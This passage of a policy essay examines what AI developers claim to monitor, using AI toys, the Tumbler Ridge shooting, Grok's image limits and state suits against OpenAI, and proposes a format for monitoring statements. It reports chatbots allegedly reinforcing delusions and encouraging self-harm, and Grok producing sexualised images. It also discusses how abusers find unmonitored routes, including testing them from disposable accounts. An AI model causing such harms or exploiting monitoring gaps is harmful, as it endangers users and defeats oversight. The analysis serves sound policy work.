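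Surveys do not settle whether parents rely on oversight when they buy AI toys. Many parents buy these toys, but the purchases alone do not show why. In a poll for Common Sense Media, 83% of parents were at least moderately concerned about toys collecting personal information, and 80% about hacking and other security problems. A worried parent might buy a toy because they assume somebody is checking it, or because they give in to a child who wants one. It is therefore a presumption that Kumma's buyers believed OpenAI was monitoring its use, and also that they acted on that belief.

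Toy sellers often reassure parents more directly than AI developers do. Curio's app tells parents that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". In PIRG's tests, Curio's rocket toy mostly avoided these subjects, but it readily talked about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology. In March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the FTC asking it to investigate toy sellers' unproven claims, such as that a toy is "a safe, gentle friend" (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). A parent who trusts such a claim will still be misled, however carefully OpenAI describes its monitoring.

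### How developers vet toy makers

PIRG next tested whether developers would notice a toy company when it signed up. In early 2026 its researchers applied for access as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. Landymore reports that the researchers then built a chatbot imitating a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

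PIRG tested only vetting. It did not put a toy on sale to see whether a developer's software would detect it, so the four developers that asked nothing might still have caught the toy later. But they had passed up the easiest chance to learn that children would be using their models. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children.

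OpenAI's rules for children's products make its monitoring harder to interpret. In its *Under 18 API Guidance*, OpenAI tells customers not to process personal data of children under 13 unless they have first set up zero data retention. This protects children's privacy, but it means OpenAI keeps its ordinary logs only for toy makers that ignore the rule. Its human reviewers may therefore be able to read more from those companies than from the ones that comply.

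The guidance makes the toy maker mainly responsible for protecting children. It must take reasonable steps to keep content suitable for them, which may include filters, monitoring and a way to escalate high-risk conversations. OpenAI "reserves the right to audit" such customers but does not promise to do so. A toy maker that has read only "we monitor and enforce" could think it needs no monitoring of its own, even though OpenAI asks it to consider some. It is unknown whether FoloToy made this mistake. Its bear may have had weak filters because the company trusted OpenAI, or because it had not tried very hard.

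### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025, and the company had banned her account but had not told the police.

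OpenAI says it considered contacting the police in 2025 but decided that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. British Columbia disputes this account. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, reports that the province alleges members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

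In *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement from August 2025, OpenAI explained that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". This described only a possibility, with a high threshold, but somebody who read it could still have expected a warning. OpenAI published the statement two months after it banned the account. It did roughly what it later described if its reviewers honestly thought the threshold was not met. But if they thought there was an imminent threat and the company's leaders overruled them, OpenAI's protection was much narrower than the statement suggested.

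Nothing reported so far indicates that the police, the school or the families expected OpenAI to warn them, or that they took fewer precautions as a result. Most of them had no reason to think about OpenAI. On the available evidence, the shooting therefore does not meet the test for false assurance, although it is by far the most serious of the AI cases. The monitoring detected the conversations, and the province objects to the decision that followed. It can argue that OpenAI should have called the police without showing that anybody was relying on a call.

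OpenAI changed its practice within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it had relaxed its criteria for contacting the police and set up a direct line to the national force. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It had also discovered that the shooter had a second account. In its post on child exploitation the previous September, OpenAI had written that its investigators watch for people who return under new accounts after a ban for illegal activity. Someone reading that sentence out of context might have assumed that OpenAI would reliably catch any banned user who returned.

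After the changes, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits in early September 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants damages to help pay for costs including a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, says that OpenAI has refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

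The province also alleges that OpenAI has not delivered the reforms it promised after Altman's apologies, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). If so, the new promises could do more damage than the old statement, because they give police forces a specific reason to expect a call from OpenAI. A force that hears nothing about a troubled teenager might be somewhat reassured by the silence.

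People relying on the promise would also need to know which products it covers. The shooter used ChatGPT, where OpenAI holds the account and can read flagged conversations. If she had used another company's companion app built on the same model, OpenAI might not have been able to give the police her name.

### Grok's image limits

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people in public on the social network X and also has its own app and website. At the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

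On 9 January, Grok's account on X announced that "image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers" (Nolan, 2026). The announcement listed no exceptions, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that people could still generate pictures in the separate Grok app without subscribing. Nonsubscribers could therefore still use Grok to undress a classmate in a picture.

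In this case there is some evidence that people believed they were protected. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that many women celebrated the change as a victory, including some who had noticed more people using Grok to undress them. PiunikaWeb is a minor website, and the women may have known that the victory was partial. The limit did make the abuse harder on X itself, where the pictures had appeared in public replies. Still, some of these women probably thought they were safer than they were. We can only presume that any of them acted on that belief, for example by posting photographs again or no longer reporting abuse.

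In mid-January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images to undress real people in countries where the law forbids it. The British government claimed "vindication", according to TechSpot. The Verge then found that people in Britain could still use free accounts to undress real women in images. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had called the announcement a "welcome development" but sensibly treated it as a claim to check and kept its investigation open.

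These limits are guardrails, and nobody at xAI claimed to monitor what people did in the app. But monitoring claims can lead to the same mistake when a company announces a protection under a model's name and the protection covers only one of the ways to access that model.

### Eight states' claims about ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring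 OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.

In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack. It concedes that "no system can be perfect" and says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

The states allege something close to all four conditions: OpenAI made claims about safety, the product was less safe than claimed, people trusted it, and some followed its advice. The states may not have to prove all four, because state consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties for a deceptive claim without showing that a particular customer relied on it.

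The suits concern ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. OpenAI writes its advertising, designs its features and normally receives its conversations. For a toy, the toy maker writes the advertising and designs the features, and OpenAI may not receive the conversations. So if the states win, they will have shown that a state can challenge an AI developer's general claims about safety, but not that OpenAI misled anybody about a talking bear. OpenAI has made a general claim of this kind about its API, saying "we monitor and enforce".

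Parental controls and break reminders are features of the ChatGPT app. A parent who reads OpenAI's defence and then sees "runs on ChatGPT" on a toy's box could easily think that the toy includes them too.

### TRUSTe's yearly checks

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they handled personal information properly, and it told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. It said that the missed checks were less than 10% of those due.

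If that figure is accurate, a visitor who trusted the seal was usually right that someone had checked the site within the past year. But checked and unchecked sites displayed the same seal, so visitors could not tell them apart.

The seal may have been a poor guide even when TRUSTe did check. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with other popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman, rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. Edelman argued that untrustworthy sites gain more from a seal than sites people already trust, so they have more reason to apply if the seal is easy to get. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, did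 not show the same problem.

Spam and unwanted software differ from bad privacy practices, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests and still meet TRUSTe's standard. Edelman also did not measure whether visitors believed in the seal or gave a site their details because of it. Websites paid for seals, presumably because they thought visitors cared, but that is only indirect evidence that visitors did. TRUSTe's misleading claim and missing checks are well documented, but it is again a presumption that visitors believed the claim and acted on it.

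Edelman's argument applies well to toys. A toy maker pays nothing extra to mention a famous model on the box. A company with no reputation of its own has the most to gain from doing so, and may also have the fewest staff to check what the toy says.

### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP had needed a certificate from an independent body to sell its implants in the EU, and it had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland for this.

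TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess PIP's quality system and the design of its implants. It visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP hid the evidence of unapproved silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not test finished implants or examine the business records that might have revealed how little approved silicone PIP was buying.

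Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty under the law on medical devices to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that certification was meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a careless certifier must compensate them.

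Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 women. The EU also changed its rules with a 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

Most of these women had probably never heard of TÜV Rheinland. Their surgeons would have seen the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and some patients may have taken comfort from it. The patients presumably believed that somebody had checked the actual implants, and they went ahead with the surgery. PIP could not lawfully have sold the implants in Europe without TÜV Rheinland's certificate, so the certifier's work made the harm possible whether or not an individual patient thought about it. No developer plays that role for a talking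 toy, because a toy maker does not need a certificate from OpenAI to sell one.

The *Schmitt* judgment suggests a workable division between routine checks and checks that follow a warning, although it does not apply to AI developers. A developer could not reasonably audit every toy that uses its API. But once PIRG had published what Kumma said, OpenAI had good reason to examine other toys on its platform, and to look again when FoloToy kept advertising OpenAI's models after the suspension.

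### Which cases needed a statement and which needed action

| Case | Suggested protection | Was it missing or narrower? | Belief | Action on the belief | What could have helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumma | OpenAI monitors companies that use its API | Probably | Presumed | Presumed | Checks on the toy; perhaps a clear statement to toy makers |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI may report imminent threats | Disputed | No evidence | No evidence | A call to the police |
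| Grok, 9 January | Only subscribers can make images | Yes | Some evidence | Presumed | A clear statement about the app, and a limit there too |
| ChatGPT suits | ChatGPT is safe | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Depends on what the states prove |
| TRUSTe | Yearly checks | Yes | Presumed | Presumed | The checks, or an end to the claim |
| PIP | Independent certification | Yes, compared with what patients would expect | Presumed | Surgery, though the reason is presumed | Unannounced visits and product tests |

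Leaving aside the states' untested allegations, none of these cases has direct evidence for all four conditions, though Grok comes closest. This lack of evidence weakens the argument that vague statements have already caused a lot of harm, but it may partly reflect how rarely anyone asks people what they think the statements cover. Researchers could survey toy makers and parents about OpenAI's sentence on monitoring, which would cost far less than any of these lawsuits.

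A clear statement would have made the most difference to what people believed about Grok. If xAI had added that the limit did not apply in the Grok app or on its website, the women who celebrated would have known that the abuse could continue there. But the statement would not have stopped anyone from making the pictures, because xAI also had to apply a limit in the app to do that.

TRUSTe clearly stated that it checked websites every year, but it skipped more than 1,000 of those checks. A developer that publishes a precise list of what it monitors also risks making a clear statement that is false, so someone at the company has to keep the list accurate when a new product launches or a classifier stops working.

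In Kumma's case, a statement could have helped if it had reached FoloToy. If OpenAI had told every customer that it does not review toys before sale, that its software may miss unsuitable conversations with children, and that the customer must test long conversations itself, a careful company would have found Kumma's problem in an afternoon. A less careful company might have ignored the warning, and then only OpenAI's own checks or a group like PIRG could have found the problem. Retailers could also have used the information to decide which toys to test.

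No statement from OpenAI about the limits of its monitoring would have protected the children in Tumbler Ridge, because they were in danger whether or not they understood those limits and could not have acted on a better explanation. The same is true of a patient who already has an implant. A statement that a company does not check something helps people who can check it themselves or choose a different product. To protect everyone else, someone in the supply chain has to do the checking.

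## Whether telling people what is not monitored protects them

The case for publishing what a developer does not monitor rests on four premises:

- outsiders think developers monitor more than they do;
- a public statement would correct that mistake;
- people who understood the limits could then protect themselves or someone else;
- the benefits would exceed the costs.

The argument holds only if all four are true. Telling parents that nobody monitors a toy corrects a mistake only if they thought someone did, and it makes them safer only if they act on it.

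### What people think somebody is checking

Nobody appears to have published a survey on who people think checks AI products. The nearest polls measure trust, and they don't suggest that the public is complacent. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of them did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) polled 1,330 American adults at about the same time and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

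Someone who thinks the government has done too little presumably doesn't imagine inspectors testing every toy, but people who distrust a company may still believe that it sees everything they type. In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), 17 of 18 women believed that chatbot companies received their conversations, for purposes that included moderation and security, though all 18 were unsure about some of what the companies did with data. The 300 people surveyed for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) also tended to doubt that their chats would stay private. A parent who dislikes the idea of OpenAI listening to a toy may therefore assume that OpenAI would notice if the toy described a massacre.

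People can also overestimate their legal protection. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month. Several wrongly believed that the law protecting what patients tell a licensed therapist also covered what they told a chatbot. Kwesi and colleagues think participants took the chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that somebody was accountable. The sample was small, and the mistake was about confidentiality, not monitoring.

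Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is a closer parallel to the toy. It runs thousands of "skills", small apps written by other companies that all speak in Alexa's voice. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 237 people, 103 of them university students and the rest workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants watched a video in which Alexa asked for a user's name and started a bedtime story, and were asked who would learn the name. The right answer was both Amazon and an outside company. Most participants did not know that outsiders could write skills. Even after the researchers explained this, participants often could not tell Amazon's own functions from outsiders', and frequent users were more likely to credit an outsider's skill to Amazon. Someone who sees "runs on ChatGPT" on a toy's box could think that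 OpenAI is responsible for the whole conversation.

People who misplace their trust in this way may also take fewer precautions. *Delegate the smartphone user?* (2013) found that most surveyed smartphone users trusted their app store, and that users disregarded security when choosing and installing apps.

The words "usage policy" may mislead people in the way that "privacy policy" does. In a 2014 quiz, Pew asked whether a company that posts a privacy policy "keeps confidential all the information it collects on users". Pew Research Center's *Half of online Americans don’t know what a privacy policy is* reports that 52% wrongly answered "true" and 44% answered "false". The sample was 1,066 adult internet users, according to MarTech's *Majority In US Don’t Know What “Privacy Policy” Really Means*. Joseph Turow, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, had found 57% making a similar mistake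 in 2003. He thinks that many people skip the policy and go by its label. But people who guessed on a true-or-false question would be wrong about half the time. The quiz therefore shows that many Americans did not know what a privacy policy does, but it is weaker evidence that half of them firmly believed it protected them.

Accountants have studied a similar mistake since the 1970s under the name "expectation gap", the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. In a 1993 study of New Zealand, Brenda Porter divided the gap into three parts. Auditors sometimes fell short of their own standards, the standards left out work that the public could reasonably expect, and the public expected some things that no auditor could reasonably provide. Porter attributed only about a third of the gap to unreasonable expectations. Explaining what an audit covers can help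 with that third, but auditors can close the rest only by doing more or better work. Similarly, a parent who wrongly believes that a developer checks a children's toy for sexual content may still be right that the developer should.

The mistake is probably common among parents, at least when a famous name is on the box. There is no comparable evidence about toy makers and other integrators. Their beliefs matter more because they decide whether to hire moderators.

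### Padlocks and headlines

A true statement can still leave people with a false belief. For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. The padlock meant that outsiders could not read or alter what passed between the browser and the site, but a fraudster's site could have one too. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark of Google surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users about a picture of an unfamiliar online shop.

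When the researchers asked people to tick everything the padlock meant, only 11% ticked just the secure connection. Another 59% ticked it along with other promises, such as that it was safe to enter data, and 30% ticked only other promises. People tend to tick several answers when a list of them looks plausible, so the survey may exaggerate the confusion. But among those who mentioned the padlock when they judged the shop, 88% of the people who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, against 75% of those who understood it.

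More explanation did not solve the problem. About a quarter of the participants who saw the shop without a padlock remarked that the padlock was missing. The researchers then showed participants Chrome's site-details panel, which confirmed that the connection was secure but not that the shop was trustworthy. Among those who had noticed the missing padlock, the share who would probably place the order rose by 62 percentage points, to 78%. The technology site Thurrott reported that Google later decided to replace Chrome's padlock with an icon that suggests settings.

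People could read too much into a list of monitored uses, as they do with the padlock icon in a browser. Suppose a developer lists toys that use its API as monitored because its classifiers look for sexual content involving minors. A parent could take this to mean that the developer has tested the toy, or that it would notice if the toy told a violent story.

A list of unmonitored uses could mislead people about whatever it leaves out. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied warnings like those Facebook attached to false news stories. Fact-checkers can't examine every story, so a story without a warning may be one they found accurate or one nobody checked. In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, and some saw a small "disputed" label on half of the false ones. The labels made people slightly less inclined to believe the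 labelled headlines and, by an even smaller amount, more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each headline on social media. One group saw no stamps, a second saw a prominent red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true ones.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
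| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would share a false headline with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Would share a false headline without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| Thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines | – | 38.3% | 16.0% |

The warning stamps made people less willing to share the false headlines that carried them, but more willing to share false headlines without a stamp. The increase disappeared when the researchers also stamped true headlines as true, because a missing stamp then meant only that nobody had checked the headline. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fact-checkers mark fewer than a third of false headlines, the warnings could increase belief in false news overall.

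Pennycook and colleagues also show, with a mathematical model, that a perfectly rational reader would make the same inference. An engineer choosing a model supplier may therefore make it too, even though they would presumably read more carefully than someone scrolling through headlines for a small payment.

Some invented figures show how this would work for monitoring. Suppose a school thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer monitors any given route to its model. The developer publishes a list of routes it does not monitor, and the school assumes that the list includes 80% of them. The school's own cloud host isn't on the list. Before the list came out, there was a 50% chance that the host was monitored and a 10% chance that it was unmonitored but would be left off the list (a fifth of the other 50%). The school should now put the chance of monitoring at 50 ÷ (50 + 10), or about 83%.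 If the developer doesn't monitor the host and forgot to list it, its honest list has made the school more confident of monitoring that doesn't happen.

If the developer instead lists 80% of the routes it does monitor, the same arithmetic gives a host missing from the list only a 17% chance of being monitored. The school might then pay for checks it doesn't need, but that mistake is much less dangerous. Readers may still expect too much of the routes on the list, as people did of the padlock. A developer can leave readers less to guess by publishing both lists, just as the researchers did by stamping true headlines as well as false ones.

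Plain statements sometimes work. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes a user of Bard, Google's chatbot now called Gemini, who remembered its notice that human reviewers process conversations and advised against entering anything private. One person's memory is weak evidence, but this is the reaction a monitoring statement should produce, and a policy page rarely will. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and Privacy*, only 22% of American adults said they always or often read a company's privacy policy before agreeing to it, and 36% said they never do.

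### Who can act on the information

The best-known critics of disclosure think that even people who receive the right information seldom use it well. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred laws requiring disclosure in three American states. They then reviewed other researchers' studies of whether such laws help and concluded that disclosures regularly fail. They think this happens because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must work out what people need to know, the company must present it properly, and readers must notice it, understand it and apply it to a decision they may never have faced before. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

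Suppose a monitoring statement protects a child using an AI toy only if five things happen. The developer must keep the statement accurate. The toy maker must read it, realise that its own access to the model is unmonitored, and add a check. That check must then work. If each step has an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance of all five happening is about 33%. That would be poor for a toy's main safeguard, but good for a measure as simple as publishing a page of text.

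*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Their argument is also narrower than Ben-Shahar's slogan. They object to laws that make companies give standard information to people facing unfamiliar choices, but they don't deny that information can help people decide. An integrator also differs from the borrowers and patients they have in mind, because choosing a model is part of its business, it probably employs engineers who read documentation, and it can ask the developer questions.

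| Reader | What they could do | What might stop them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrator | Run its own classifier, hire moderators or choose a route that somebody monitors | Cost, or a launch date |
| School or nursery | Ask the supplier who reviews flagged conversations, or buy something else | Staff may not know what to ask |
| Regulator | Compare the statement with what the company does, and look harder at unmonitored routes | Limited powers and staff |
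| Insurer | Charge more to cover a product that nobody monitors, or require checks | Too few past claims to set a price |
| Parent | Stay in the room, or leave the toy in the shop | May not know which model or route the toy uses |
| Child or bystander | Almost nothing | Does not know that the statement exists |

Some readers who could act will need help finding information. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a survey in which nearly half of the early-years practitioners did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children. Buyers with good information may still give it little weight. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, concedes that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions.

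Parents may not act even on fears they already have. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 UK parents commissioned by BSI, the British standards body. Three-quarters worried that internet-connected AI toys would expose their child to unwanted content or data risks. Yet 54% were likely to let their child play with an AI toy unsupervised, slightly more than the 51% who would allow unsupervised play outside on the street. Telling these parents that nobody monitors the toy might do little to change their behavior.

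In the same survey, 91% of parents said a recognised safety mark for AI toys would be important. BSI sells testing and certification, so it has an interest in that answer. Parents could also misread such a mark, as people misread the padlock. The CE mark already on many toys covers dangers such as choking, but a parent might easily think it also covers what the toy says.

A monitoring statement can therefore protect a child or a bystander only if it prompts someone else to act. A regulator or an independent assessor may be the most useful reader, because it can check whether the statement is true. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* describes a Connecticut law, signed by the governor in June 2026, that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess AI systems against goals the state sets. An assessor could test a claim that classifiers check every request to an API, but would struggle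 to test "we monitor use".

### What honesty could cost a developer

Requiring AI companies to disclose more would be popular. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 American adults, 89% supported making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. But people can support such a rule without intending to read the results, and the survey doesn't measure the downsides of disclosure.

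A monitoring statement takes little effort to write and somewhat more to keep accurate. For many developers, losing customers would be a bigger problem. In the padlock survey, 74% of the people who saw the shop with a padlock would probably have gone ahead with their order, compared with 50% of those who saw the same shop without one. Similarly, a developer that admits a gap in its monitoring could lose toy makers to a competitor that has the same gap but doesn't disclose it.

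The headline experiments suggest that a developer's admission of what it does not monitor might even make its competitor look better monitored than before. This is a good reason for developers to publish the limits of their monitoring together, or for a regulator to require them all to publish, especially as the law already gives each developer some reason to stay silent.

### Telling abusers where to go

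A list of unmonitored routes could also help someone who wants to make abuse images or plan a cyberattack find the places where the developer is least likely to notice.

The most capable abusers can find out what is not monitored without being told. Anyone who runs a downloaded model knows that the developer can't see how it is used, and cloud hosts already publish a good deal about who reviews what. A determined abuser can also test whether an access route is monitored by breaking the rules from a disposable account. Toy makers and parents won't do that, so keeping the limits of monitoring secret mostly withholds them from people who would use the information to take precautions.

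This reply is weaker for gaps that abusers would not otherwise find. If Anthropic had announced at the time that its bioweapons classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations, it would have told those contractors where to ask a dangerous question. Computer security researchers have a sensible convention of telling the company about a flaw privately and publishing it once the company has had time to fix it. A developer could publish lasting limits immediately, such as a host whose traffic it never receives, and publish temporary faults after fixing them. It can also say whether a route is monitored without revealing what triggers a flag.

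Some casual abusers would still learn something useful. For the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons, a developer could reasonably describe its monitoring to the public in general terms and give the details to a regulator.

### Disclosure as an excuse

Once a developer has published a limit of its monitoring, its managers may feel less need to do anything about it. An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, supports this worry. People estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

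When the experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest to the estimators, the conflicted advisers gave even higher figures. The estimators allowed for some of the bias but not enough, and their estimates were less accurate than those of estimators who hadn't been told about the conflict. Cain and his co-authors suggested that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt that misleading someone was more acceptable after a warning.

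A developer's managers could easily feel the same way about a warning. If the company has said publicly that it doesn't monitor cloud hosts, they may decide that a toy maker who uses one has accepted the risk, even though the child who plays with the toy never agreed to it. Lawmakers may relax too. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that mandated disclosure can displace better regulation, and in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) they urge policymakers to decide which problems need a real regulatory response.

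The best reply is that a developer, unlike the advisers, can close the gap or require a host to do the checking. *Nothing to Declare* (Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports later experiments in which advisers could decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it. If toy makers and insurers keep asking about a published gap, the developer also has a reason to close it, because admitting it loses business.

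This objection is still harder to answer than the one about abusers. These experiments all tested individuals, whereas a company can weigh the lost business against the cost of reviewers and decide to leave the gap open. The reply works only if some customers care enough to ask, and nobody has shown that they do.

### Pressure to watch private conversations

If a developer announces that it does not monitor something, journalists and politicians may demand that it start. If it did, users would lose any protection they had from not being monitored. The women who discussed their use of chatbots for sexual and reproductive health had reason to want privacy, and eight of the 18 recognised that their data might reach the government or the police. The people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed used chatbots to discuss their mental health. If developers responded to public pressure by reading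 more of these conversations, some users might stop asking for help.

But developers face this pressure whether or not they publish a list. The Tumbler Ridge shooting led OpenAI to relax its criteria for contacting the police. A developer that publishes its limits can defend them before a crisis, for example by explaining that a clinic's own staff review the clinic's conversations. Publishing them would also help people who want privacy. A patient could choose a service knowing that the developer neither keeps nor reviews its conversations, whereas now she has to guess.

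Not every gap in monitoring requires the developer to monitor more. If a toy maker checks its toy's answers, the developer's staff don't have to read what a child has said. But people who have just heard about a child's death may have little patience for that argument, and a developer that publishes the limits of its monitoring should expect to have to defend some of them after a tragedy like that.

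## What a monitoring statement should contain

A developer that may have to defend the limits of its monitoring should first write them down precisely. There seems to be no standard format for this, so the nine fields, sample wording and worked example below are a new proposal. Parts of it borrow from existing documents and from research published in 2025 and 2026. The sample wording is written for an imaginary developer called Alder.

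OpenAI says it monitors "activity on our services", so an integrator has to guess which routes to the model that covers. Alder would write: "Our software checks every request to our own API for sexual content involving minors. It does not check requests that go through a cloud host or to a downloaded copy." A toy maker that uses a cloud host could then tell that it needs its own filter.

### The nine fields

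| Field | Alder's wording |
| --- | --- |
| Routes covered | "We monitor our own app and our own API, including accounts with zero data retention." |
| Harms looked for | "We look for sexual content involving minors, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, and help with weapons or cyberattacks. We do not check whether answers are accurate or suit a child's age." |
| Automated or human review | "Software checks every request and answer, and misses some harmful ones. Our staff read some of what it flags, but nothing from accounts with zero data retention." |
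| What we can see of end users | "We see the text and our customer's account. We usually do not know who the user is, how old they are or what the product looks like." |
| Usual response | "We may block an answer, warn the customer or close its account. We report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities. We contact the police if a reviewer believes that somebody's life is in immediate danger." |
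| Uses not monitored | "We do not monitor use through cloud hosts or use of downloaded models." |
| Who is responsible there | "Our customers must check those uses themselves. We do not verify that they do." |
| How to report harm | "Anyone can use our public form, without an account and without knowing which model the product uses. Please write within 30 days, because we then delete most conversations." |
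| Date, version and evidence | "Version 7, 1 December 2026, valid until 1 March 2027. An outside assessor tested our API coverage in October 2026." |

People often read extra promises into a true statement. Many took the browser padlock to mean that a website was trustworthy, when it meant only that the connection was encrypted. To prevent a similar misunderstanding, Alder lists two things that it does not look for.

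The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers disclose whether their monitoring covers all of a model's internal reasoning or only its final output, and what risk remains. This matters most for AI agents, which may take many steps before a user sees any result, so monitoring only the final output could miss a harmful step.

A developer could describe what it can see using the three kinds of information in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026): how integrators use the model, how people use the finished application, and what harm results. Alder's API traffic shows how integrators use the model and part of what their users type, but it rarely shows what harm followed unless somebody complains. Companies can see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says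 Cobbe and colleagues named the "accountability horizon".

The sentence about the police needs the most care. A school would learn almost nothing from a statement that Alder "may" contact the police, but Alder can keep a firmer promise only if it has enough reviewers. It should say what it actually does and add that it often cannot identify the person in danger.

OpenAI already promises to tell people, "as appropriate", whether it acted on their complaint. Alder should also forward a complaint when another company is better placed to act on it.

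### Deciding who is responsible for the gaps

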